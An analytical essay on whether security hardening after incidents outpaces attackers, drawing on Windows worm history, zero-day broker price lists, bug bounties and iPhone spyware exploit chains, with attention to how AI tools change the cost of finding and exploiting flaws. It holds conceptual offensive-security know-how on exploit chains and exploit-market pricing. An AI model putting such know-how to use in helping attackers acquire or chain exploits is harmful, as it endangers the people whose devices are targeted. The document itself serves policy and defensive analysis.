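# Does hardening after incidents outpace attackers in automated cyber conflict?

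## What it means for a defence to become costlier to defeat

Hardening means changing a system so that it takes more effort or money to attack. Software makers and network owners do much of it after an attack succeeds. The software maker repairs the flaw that allowed the attack, and sometimes also rebuilds part of the product so that similar attacks fail.

Experts disagree about how well defence has fared. The Columbia University scholar Jason Healey argued in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) that attackers had held the overall advantage for decades. A month later Lee Holmes, a security architect at Microsoft, wrote in the company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the world was far more secure than it had been 20 years earlier. Both can be right, because well-built software can get much harder to break while attackers as a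 group do better than ever. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems can do part of the work of finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

### From a flaw to access

Most programming mistakes are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security, for example by making a program reveal a password or run the attacker's own instructions. An exploit is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability to produce such an effect on demand. Developing one can be difficult. A flaw that crashes a program is often easy to trigger, but turning the crash into control of the program may take skilled people weeks.

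A single exploit seldom gives an attacker much access on a modern phone or web browser. The part of the browser that opens web pages runs in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the device. An attacker who takes over that part through a malicious page needs another exploit to escape the sandbox, and perhaps a third to control the core of the operating system. Security researchers call this sequence an exploit chain. If the software's maker fixes a flaw that the chain relies on, the chain stops working until the attacker finds a replacement. Miller (2019), in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, described two decades of change at Microsoft as a move from easily exploited flaws to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits".

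The cost to defeat a target is the money, skilled labour and time an attacker needs to gain access, meaning the ability to read files or issue commands on the target's machine. It doesn't include what the attacker does afterwards, such as theft, spying or installing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

The effort needed to defeat a defence depends heavily on timing. A zero-day is a vulnerability, or an exploit for one, that the product's maker does not know of or has not yet patched (corrected with an update), so owners have no fix to install. An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually patched, but still present on machines whose owners have not updated them. N-days take less work to exploit because attackers can use the public description and the patch to find the flaw.

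The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifying number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in a real attack, and a clear remedy. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstration code do not count as evidence, but a failed attack does, even one on a decoy machine. KEV is therefore good evidence of which flaws attackers try to exploit, but not of how much damage they do.

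### Patches, added protections and the removal of a class

An attacker's return from an exploit comes down to a short sum:

return = (gain per use × number of uses) − (cost of finding the flaw + cost of building the exploit)

Patching one flaw reduces the number of times an attacker can use the exploit, since it fails on every updated machine. The rest of the calculation doesn't change. The attacker keeps the skills and tools, and a similar mistake elsewhere in the same program will work just as well.

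Added protections make many software flaws harder to exploit without removing them. An operating system can randomize where it keeps its code in memory, so that an attacker cannot rely on finding a particular piece of code at a known location. It can also refuse to run instructions from areas of memory meant only for data. In Microsoft's *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2011), Miller pointed out that such protections do not depend on any single vulnerability and so work against flaws that nobody has found yet. They raise the cost of building an exploit, but Miller conceded that other software makers had been slow to adopt them and that administrators worried about speed and compatibility.

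Removing a class of flaw means making a whole type of mistake impossible, or nearly so. The most important type is the memory-safety flaw, an error in how a program handles memory, such as writing past the end of its reserved space. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) traced most of the numbered vulnerabilities the company had fixed to memory errors in C and C++, languages that leave much of the memory handling to the programmer. If programmers switch to a language that prevents these errors, attackers lose that source of flaws in new code and must work harder to find a usable one. Old code doesn't benefit until someone rewrites it.

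Makers combine all three, partly because none of them fully solves the problem. According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Miller told a conference audience that most of the classes of flaw known more than 20 years earlier still existed and that new ones had appeared.

### The Windows worms

Microsoft learned much of this from worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help. On 18 June 2001, a security firm published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft offered a patch. A month later, a worm called Code Red exploited the flaw. The internet-measurement group CAIDA, in *Code-Red Worms*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July. Another worm, Nimda, followed the same year. Michael Howard, then on Microsoft's security staff, recalled that the two worms led some customers to reconsider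 using the company's web server.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when a new feature conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". He also asked for designs that would sharply reduce the number of flaws and for a way to get fixes to customers automatically (full text in The Register, *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002).

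Slammer, a tiny worm that attacked Microsoft's database software, struck on 25 January 2003, when a patch had been available for six months. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that it doubled in number every 8.5 seconds at first, against about 37 minutes for Code Red, and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines and caused cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. Network operators began to filter the traffic within an hour, far too late to prevent the infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast had to be automatic.

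The Blaster worm followed on 11 August 2003, only 26 days after Microsoft had released the patch. *Happy Anniversary MSBlast* (CRN, 2004) repeated Microsoft's own count of nearly 10 million victims. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that Microsoft decided within days to change the firewall settings on new copies of Windows XP.

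Microsoft's larger response was Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004. Steve Riley's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* lists Microsoft's aims at the time, which included "Make attackers work harder" and limiting the damage from worms even on machines without the latest patches. The second aim was a change of approach, after three years in which patches had arrived in time but gone uninstalled. The update switched on a firewall that by default rejected incoming traffic the user had not requested. Microsoft also rebuilt many core Windows files with a check against a common memory error, according to Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*, and improved the automatic updating that Gates had asked for.

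Most of the testimony about how much this achieved comes from Microsoft's own staff, who had reason to think well of it. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has spent his career finding flaws in Windows, is a better witness. Writing for the same anniversary as Holmes, he judged that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than 20 years before, "and yet there are more places to look".

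WannaCry showed that many systems can remain exposed even when a fix is available. On 12 May 2017 this self-spreading ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and care trusts in England's National Health Service and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health service's IT body had sent out critical alerts to patch in March and April. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines. Before the attack, the same IT body had inspected cyber-security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems.

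### Three questions in place of one

Healey's article distinguishes defending a single system from the contest between all attackers and all defenders across the internet, and these results can be sorted the same way. His example is log4j, a piece of software inside hundreds of millions of devices, in which a severe flaw came to light in December 2021. An owner with money and staff can patch a single server well, but Healey thought only the best-resourced organisations were likely to succeed in the worldwide push to patch tens of millions of systems.

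Asking whether hardening is working involves three separate questions: whether a given target costs more to break than it did, whether the attacker has a cheaper target elsewhere, and whether total harm falls. A yes to the first does not settle the other two, as a small invented example shows.

In a hypothetical town with ten banks and 500 clinics, a gang attacks any target that is profitable. At first, breaking into a bank costs the gang $50,000 and brings in $200,000. Breaking into a clinic costs $5,000 and brings in $4,000, so the gang leaves the clinics alone. After a bad year, the banks spend heavily on hardening, which raises the cost of attacking one tenfold, to $500,000. Meanwhile, a new tool cuts the cost of attacking a clinic to $1,000. A bank that is broken into loses $300,000, including clean-up, and a clinic loses $10,000.

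| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of attacking a bank | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of attacking a clinic | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Victims | 10 banks | 500 clinics |
| Total loss | $3 million | $5 million |

The banks are ten times harder to rob and the town is worse off, but the banks did not waste their money. If they had done nothing, the gang would have robbed both banks and clinics, for a loss of $8 million. Hardening the banks would have brought the loss to zero if the clinics had stayed expensive to attack. Harm can therefore rise even when hardening works, and a fair test has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the hardening.

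When a defence becomes harder to defeat, attackers can switch to an easier way into the same victim instead of choosing another victim. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, a 2026 paper on the economics of finding flaws, cites Verizon figures in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through abused login credentials in 22%. Even a bank with perfect software could therefore be breached through an employee's password.

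Four kinds of record help answer the three questions. Exploit prices, including the lists that some buyers publish, reflect both the cost of making a working exploit for a named product and the demand for it. Vulnerability lifetimes run from a flaw's entry into code, or its private discovery, until someone discloses or fixes it. They show how long an attacker can expect a flaw to stay useful. Exploitation timing is the number of days from a patch to the first known attack. It shows how long owners have to install the fix, and it is negative when the attack came first. Loss records come closest to measuring total harm, but they include only what victims noticed and somebody reported.

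### What automation changes

In the invented town, the gang's new tool did the damage, and AI is a similar kind of tool. Labour makes up much of the cost of finding flaws, building exploits and fixing the flaws found. AI can cut all three costs, but there is no reason to expect it to cut them equally.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost each. Niche and custom-built systems, which attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual work, then become worth attacking. Moore and colleagues made a similar point in 2003 about the Slammer worm. They noted that software on fewer than 20,000 machines had seemed a poor target for worms, but that a worm as fast as Slammer could find nearly all of those machines in under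 an hour.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that a system that finds flaws quickly for an attacker can find them for the software's maker first. They add that defenders in critical sectors adopt AI tools slowly because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers can try anything and tolerate failures. AI also speeds up the installation of fixes less readily. Riley noted that owners often need to test an update before installing it, and a hospital that has a patch must still find time to take its machines out of service.

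*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this race mathematically. In the model, vulnerabilities appear and remain until defenders first discover and then patch them, while the attackers exploiting each one multiply. In one version, the attackers' growth rate has to stay below both the defenders' discovery rate and their patching rate.

A simpler case than the paper's gives the intuition. Suppose one attacker knows of a flaw, the number of attackers grows exponentially at rate *g*, and defenders have a constant chance *d* per day of discovering it. The expected number of attackers at the moment of discovery is *d* / (*d* − *g*). If *d* is twice *g*, that number is 2. If AI then doubles *d* and triples *g*, it rises to 4. If AI instead doubles *d* and quadruples *g*, the two rates are equal and the expected number has no limit, so defenders lose control even though they discover flaws twice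 as fast as before.

The paper's own numerical example has a similar result. AI speeds up patching, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited. In the model, a fixed defensive budget does best when it balances discovery and patching. These results show that a large improvement in one part of defence can be worth little if another part lags, but because the model's numbers were chosen, they don't show how close real networks are to the point where expected exploits become unlimited.

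*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) disputes the idea that cheaper discovery of flaws makes attackers proportionally more capable, because so much real intrusion relies on known flaws and slow patching. It suggests that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix. That seems right for an organisation like the health service in 2017, which had received alerts but still had unpatched machines. Faster fixes would have done little for the victim of a zero-day, because work on a fix can't start until someone on the defending side finds the flaw.

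## What exploit buyers have paid since 2015

A government agency can buy a zero-day exploit from a specialist firm, or from a broker who buys from independent researchers and resells. Most of this trade is secret, but a few brokers advertise the most they will pay for each kind of exploit, and those sums have risen a great deal. Many people take the rise as evidence that hardening works. Schneier (2019), in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, read one broker's increases as a sign that demand was growing and that the targets were getting harder to break reliably. But growing demand would raise prices even if the targets were no harder to break than before.

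### The published offers

Zerodium, a US-based broker that opened in 2015, was the first to publish a full price list. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, sells to institutional clients. Operation Zero, a Russian firm, says it works with private and government organisations in Russia.

The most expensive product on their lists is a zero-click chain, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything. A one-click chain works only if the owner opens a link. The table shows the highest advertised price for each target, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

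| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android phone | Browser | Messaging app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | – |
| 2016–2017 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | – | – | $500,000 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | – | $500,000 | $1 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
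| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | – | – |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $3–3.5 million | $3–5 million |

The figures for 2015 to 2017, and several of the browser and messaging prices, come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from price lists, court records and leaked documents. These figures are less trustworthy than the rest. Schneier reported the main January 2019 prices, and 9to5Mac (2019) and PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* covered the changes that September. CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* compared Crowdfense's 2024 prices with those of 2019. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reported the $20 million offer.

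Of the three brokers, only Crowdfense still has a usable public price list. SecurityWeek reported that Zerodium appeared to have closed in early 2025, leaving only an encryption key on its web page. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. According to *Edge Under Siege*, an April 2026 survey by the security company TrendAI, Crowdfense's offers for iPhone and Android exploit chains were the same as in 2024.

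Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or roughly 18% a year. US consumer prices rose about 23% over the same period, so the 2024 offer was worth about $5.7 million in 2019 dollars, and growth after inflation was about 14% a year. If the $5 million at the bottom of the 2024 range is the better guide, growth was about 11% a year before inflation and 6% after.

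Zerodium's list gives a much higher figure. Its iPhone offer rose fourfold between November 2015 and September 2019, or about 44% a year, but then stayed flat, so the average over the firm's whole life was about 16%. The main academic study of these lists, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022) by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, also put growth in published offers at about 44% a year, according to the compilation. That estimate predates Crowdfense's 2024 list. Because the rate varies so much with the broker and years chosen, these figures support little more than the claim that offers rose quickly, especially before 2020.

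### What "up to" leaves out

Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth Security, which sold exploits to the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and he now runs a similar firm. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he explained why Zerodium's offer of up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit was a poor guide to what a particular exploit would sell for.

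The top price is for an ideal exploit, and Dowd said brokers almost never come across one. Buyers want to know which makers' phones the exploit works on, whether it can identify the phone before attacking, whether a failed attempt freezes the screen, and whether the attacker needs only a phone number or must put radio equipment near the target. Dowd's example was Stagefright, a group of Android flaws that caused alarm in 2015 because they affected most phones then in use. He thought they were worth far less than the fortune commentators supposed, because the leading public researchers of the time never turned them into a quiet, reliable attack by text message.

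Researchers often spend most of their effort turning an exploit that works on their own two phones into one that succeeds 95% of the time on many models. The seller then has to maintain it, because an update can break the exploit without fixing the flaw.

Hardening raises the price by adding to this work. Dowd said a full chain might now need five parts where it once needed three, giving updates more parts to break. If each part had a 90% chance of surviving a year of updates, a three-part chain would last the year 73% of the time and a five-part chain 59%. In about 2018 he began to predict that far fewer people would have a full chain and that prices would pass $10 million. Public offers outside Russia have risen toward that figure but have not reached it.

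Dowd sells these chains, so he benefits if buyers believe they are hard to make. He does not obviously benefit from saying that buyers almost never pay the famous prices, so that part of his account is easier to believe.

### What buyers have actually paid

Confirmed sales are rare. In 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Zerodium, a broker, was then offering researchers $500,000 for a more powerful tool, a chain of exploits that could take over an iPhone remotely. The two prices need not match, because the FBI was buying a finished product from a company, while Zerodium was offering to buy from researchers at the start of the process.

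Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker, show how far a seller might lower a price. The company paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit after the seller had asked for $150,000. Both were much cheaper than an exploit chain for a phone.

The widest gap between offer and payment is at Operation Zero. SecurityWeek reported that the firm acquired eight zero-day exploits from an executive at a US defence contractor, who is now in jail. The compilation puts the payment at $1.3 million, or about $162,000 each. It makes too much of the gap by treating it as the most important fact in the market. The $20 million offer was for a complete phone chain, while the eight exploits were a mixed lot about which little is public. The seller had also stolen them and so was in a poor position to bargain. The average is still below the $200,000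 that CPO Magazine gave as the bottom of Operation Zero's range for phone exploits.

Buyers can offer very different prices for the same flaw. In the 2000s, the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux zero-day to US government agencies. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

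The closest public comparison of iPhone exploit prices over time is between a 2012 sale to a US government contractor for $250,000 and the FBI's purchase four years later. The price rose about 38% a year between the two, close to the growth rate of Zerodium's offers over the following few years. But the two sales were of different products, and the public record has no similar pair for the years since 2019, when offers rose into the millions.

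### Prices that rise or fall for other reasons

Zerodium's price changes of September 2019 are the best test of whether prices follow difficulty. The firm cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million and, for the first time, offered more for Android than for the iPhone. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told reporters that iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market. Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* appeared days after Google revealed a years-long campaign that used many iPhone exploits. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer emergency team, relayed the explanation that Android's price was higher because Google and Samsung had improved its security.

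So prices rose when exploits were scarce and fell when they were plentiful, as they should if they reflect how hard a target is to exploit. But a glut can have causes other than a weak target. Zerodium had tripled its iPhone offer in 2016, and a large offer draws more people into the search. When iPhone prices fell on another occasion, the broker De Gregorio, whose firm Zeronomicon also bought exploits, told SecurityWeek that payouts for browser exploits had gone through the same adjustment years earlier.

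Exclusivity may matter more. Dowd said that a decade ago a firm could sell the same exploit to a series of agencies, even within one country, because exploits lasted a long time and defenders rarely caught them in use. Agencies now worry that another, careless customer will expose a tool they paid for, and he expected them to insist increasingly on being the only buyer. If a firm used to sell an iPhone chain to five agencies for $1 million each and now sells one to a single agency for $5 million, the price has risen fivefold, but the seller's income is the same and the chain may be no harder to make. In a 2024 advert on a criminal forum, a seller wanted half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for an exploit against Fortinet's firewall software, and twice that for exclusive rights.

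Demand also varies with the buyer. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes seven kinds of buyer and argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff to whoever holds it. American agencies want stealth and accuracy, which steers them towards more expensive exploits, according to DeSombre Bernsen (2025) in *Crash (exploit) and burn*. A leaked US budget for 2013 gave the National Security Agency $25.1 million for secret purchases of vulnerabilities. That would buy three to five iPhone exploit chains at Crowdfense's 2024 prices, so budgets must have grown as well.

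Operation Zero's $20 million is the least informative number in the table. CXOToday attributed the high Russian prices largely to the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed, and sellers who risk prosecution will want more money. Publicity is another motive, since a small firm that names an enormous sum gets free coverage around the world. Operation Zero itself said that rivals already paid more than their outdated public lists showed. *Russian 0day thirst traps*, by a former exploit broker who writes as the grugq, considers an earlier case in which the firm offered three times Zerodium's price for exploits against the messaging app Signal, and calls attempts to interpret such prices "mostly speculation". The 2026 sanctions further raise the risk of selling to the firm. According to Rescana's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* (2026), they took effect on 24 February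 and were the first use of a US law on stolen intellectual property against an exploit broker.

Despite these caveats, there is a fairly strong case that taking over an up-to-date phone costs more than it did in 2015. Offers and the prices in the few known sales both rose, and Dowd's account offers an explanation. The size of the increase is much less certain, because some unknown part of it pays for exclusivity and some comes from buyers having more money.

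The cost of a year's access also depends on how long an exploit lasts. A $2 million exploit that lasts two years costs $1 million per year of access, while a $3 million exploit that lasts six months costs $6 million per year. Dowd said exploits now tend to last less time, which would mean that price lists understate how much harder phones have become to exploit.

### The cheap end of the market

According to Dowd, some buyers who can't afford a full chain settle for an exploit that copies a single file instead of taking over the phone, and smaller agencies fall back on second-rate tools or n-days. The gang in the invented town did the same when it left the hardened banks for the clinics.

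Exploits for some targets are much cheaper on Crowdfense's list. In April 2026 it offered up to $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router, and $50,000 for common home routers. It offered 50 to 70 times as much for an iPhone chain as for the firewall exploit, though taking over a firewall can give an attacker access to an entire company. Offers for desktop software were in between, at $1 million for a Windows zero-click chain and $300,000 for the Firefox browser.

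TrendAI argues that firewall exploits are underpriced for the access they give, and that this is why state spies favour them. TrendAI sells security products and runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the makers, so it knows these prices well but also has a commercial interest in the warning. The simplest explanation for a low price is that such exploits are plentiful, though the company behind the firewall is just as exposed either way.

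Prices on criminal forums are lower still, but these are asking prices from anonymous sellers, some of whom are surely lying. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that a zero-day typically sold for more than $5,000 and lost most of its value once a patch came out. In 2024, forum sellers asked about $1,000 for a flaw in a household internet-connected device and $50,000 to $250,000 for Windows exploits. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded an $80,000 asking price that May for an exploit against Joomla, a system for building websites.

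The exploits advertised on forums are different as well. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE reviewed forum adverts for exploits from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% were for Microsoft products, 15% for the website software WordPress (nearly always its add-ons) and 7% for Fortinet products. Only a quarter of the sellers said their exploit worked on current versions. Some deals closed in under six hours.

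The criminal market probably has more to do with ordinary harm than the market for iPhone exploit chains. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation (2017)*, a study of a Russian criminal market, found that market activity was strongly correlated with whether attackers went on to exploit a flaw. It also found that prices matched or exceeded those in legal vulnerability markets, so the criminals were not buying only what nobody else wanted. Nothing in the forum evidence suggests that hardening has made exploits too expensive for them.

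### Bounties from the makers

Software makers also pay for flaws, so that they can fix them. In 2019 Schneier complained that these bounties were orders of magnitude below brokers' offers. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to the most sophisticated spyware, and bonuses can take a reward above $5 million. Without bonuses, the $2 million is 29% to 40% of Crowdfense's offer for an iPhone chain, but the researcher takes no legal risk and doesn't have to keep the exploit working.

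Advertised bounties are also maximums. Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. And a company can set its bounties at whatever level it likes. Weeks after the increase, Apple cut its rewards for macOS flaws by between 50% and 83% (Saleem, *Does Apple Hate Macs?*), although Macs had not become that much easier to break in that time.

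Google's changes in 2026 are more revealing, because Google gave a reason for raising some prices and cutting others. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), a May notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says that AI tools had caused a surge of reports, many of them poor or of no practical use to an attacker, so Google shifted its rewards towards proven impact. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for a zero-click chain that defeats the security chip in Google's Pixel phones and survives a restart. The reward for a chain that does not survive a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000, according to HotHardware.

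For the Chrome browser, some rewards for single bugs are now a tenth of what they were, but a full exploit chain still earns up to $250,000. SecurityWeek also reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in total in 2026. In this single repricing by one company of bugs in its own products, rewards for isolated bugs fell while rewards for complete attacks held steady or rose.

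Apple responded to the same surge by limiting how many open reports one researcher can have, with the option to ask for more, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The bounty programme stayed open and its top reward remained $2 million, although a widely read essay on the exploit market said in August 2026 that Apple had paused the programme. According to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, Apple can suspend a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated AI findings that the researcher hasn't checked, and can expel someone after more than two suspensions.

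Apple's cap on bug reports kept the security startup Bynario from reporting a bug that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including that one, but hit the cap after sending Apple only five reports in 2026. Apple has since contacted the firm and is reviewing its findings.

### The half-day

*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that AI has created a new kind of product, the half-day. This is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but that somebody else will probably find soon because AI models search the software so heavily. A half-day works as well as any zero-day for a short time. But its owner has to assume that competitors, adversaries and the maker's own staff are close to finding the flaw too, and so must sell and use it quickly.

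Hardening that shortens an exploit's working life would make it less valuable to buyers. According to the news site ForkLog, they mainly want a guaranteed period of covert access, and the bug itself is secondary. Contracts can reflect this by spreading out payment. Hacking Team paid for one exploit in three instalments, and some sellers stop being paid if the bug is patched before the last instalment.

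Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $1.2 million for an exploit in twelve monthly payments of $100,000, which stop if the exploit stops working. If there is a 3% chance each month that someone finds and fixes the flaw, the seller can expect about $1.02 million. If AI searching raises that chance to 15%, the expected total falls to about $570,000. The advertised price is still $1.2 million, so public price lists could stay the same for years while actual payments fell by almost half.

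Some evidence supports the mechanism. MacRumors noted that a single iPhone update in 2026 fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, and Apple credited AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI with finding some of them. Those may or may not be the flaws that exploit sellers hold, depending on how often two searchers find the same one. d'Antoine gives no prices. She points to the sharp rise in published vulnerabilities but concedes that it doesn't correspond one-to-one with usable exploits. She also runs Margin Research, a firm in this market that would probably benefit if customers took her advice to decide faster and work more closely with industry.

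If half-days do become normal, a buyer who wants a year of continuous access would have to replace the exploit several times, so a lower price per exploit would not mean that targets had become easier to defeat. The yearly cost would fall only if AI made new exploits cheaper faster than it shortened their lives.

### A cheap bug and a working chain

The argument that it won't do so soon comes from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, two of whose three authors work at Bynario, the startup that hit Apple's cap. The paper separates what it costs to produce something from what a buyer will pay, which also depends on scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and cheaper substitutes. It then breaks the cost of a useful flaw into stages. A model generates candidate reports, someone checks which are real, and someone works out which of the real ones an attacker could exploit. The cost of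 each exploitable flaw is

(cost of generating + cost of checking + cost of testing exploitability) / number of exploitable flaws found

With some invented numbers, generating 1,000 reports might cost $20 each, or $20,000. An expert paid $100 an hour spends two hours checking each report, which adds $200,000 and leaves 100 real flaws. Testing each flaw takes 20 hours, which adds another $200,000, and 10 turn out to be exploitable. Each exploitable flaw has cost $42,000, and would still cost $40,000 if the model were free. Cheaper generation therefore barely matters as long as people do the checking and testing. A phone chain also needs several exploitable flaws and the engineering to make them work together.

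The example's weak point is its assumption that people still do the work after the first stage. If AI also halved the cost of checking and testing, the figure would drop to $22,000. The paper cites demonstrations in which Anthropic's models developed exploits on their own, so AI has already begun to reduce costs beyond the first stage.

Finding the flaws may also be a smaller part of the total work than the prices suggest. In January 2026 Project Zero (2026), Google's in-house team of flaw hunters, reported how long it took to find the two flaws in a zero-click chain it had built against a Pixel phone. One researcher found the first in less than two days, after roughly three weeks of preparation, and another found the second in less than one day. Those times are short for a category in which brokers advertise $5 million, and they fit Dowd's claim that most of the work comes afterwards, in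 making an exploit reliable across many phones and keeping it reliable. If so, the prices of full chains will hold up until AI can do that engineering too. Google's 2026 bounties are consistent with this so far, but they are what a phone maker chose to pay. Crowdfense last had a public reason to revise its price list in 2024, and its next revision will be a better test. If browser prices fall while phone chain prices hold steady, the market will reflect d'Antoine's half-day.

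## The iPhone after the spyware attacks

The attacks themselves are better evidence of how hard the iPhone is to break than prices, which also depend on demand and exclusivity. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly found spyware that private companies sell to governments on the iPhones of journalists and activists. Apple patched the flaws it used each time and also built several new protections that the spyware makers then had to get past.

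### Attacks through messages

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware. Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found that the link would have installed Pegasus, the Israeli company NSO Group's program, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. The exploit chain, which the researchers named Trident, used three memory-safety flaws, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. Apple fixed all three in about ten days.

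Mansoor's suspicion protected him because the attack required him to tap the link. Citizen Lab reported that four years later, in July and August 2020, NSO's customers hacked 36 phones belonging to staff of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. They used a zero-click chain that arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and needed no tap, so that kind of caution no longer helped.

That chain did not work on iOS 14, the iPhone operating system Apple released in September 2020. iOS 14 introduced BlastDoor, a tightly sandboxed program that unpacks incoming messages, so a flaw in the unpacking code was no longer enough to reach the rest of the phone. Project Zero analyzed iOS 14 and described BlastDoor in January 2021. It also found that the phone now waited longer after each crash before restarting the message service, which slowed attacks that relied on many attempts.

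NSO got around BlastDoor within months. Citizen Lab found a new zero-click chain, FORCEDENTRY, on a Saudi activist's phone and traced its use back to at least February 2021, about five months after iOS 14 came out. The chain exploited image-handling code that Apple had left outside BlastDoor. Project Zero's researchers ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen. Apple patched the flaw on 13 September 2021 and later moved the image handling inside BlastDoor. Getting back in therefore took NSO exceptional work, but its customers could then use the exploit for at least seven months.

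### Lockdown Mode

In September 2022 Apple took a different approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches features off. It blocks most kinds of message attachment, link previews, FaceTime calls from strangers and some of the technology that speeds up complicated web pages. An attacker can't exploit a flaw in code that the phone never runs. The phone becomes less convenient, so Apple recommends the setting only to the few people spyware customers are likely to target.

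The attacks on ordinary phones continued. On 7 September 2023 Citizen Lab disclosed BLASTPASS, another zero-click NSO exploit chain. It worked against the newest iOS at the time, and Citizen Lab had found it on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. Apple released a patch the same day. Citizen Lab added that, according to Apple, Lockdown Mode would have blocked the attack.

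Operation Triangulation had come to light three months earlier, when the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on its own employees' iPhones. The attackers got in through iMessage without the user clicking anything. They used four zero-days, one of which bypassed a hardware protection through a chip feature that Apple had never documented. Some infections dated from 2019, so the attackers had gone undetected for about four years.

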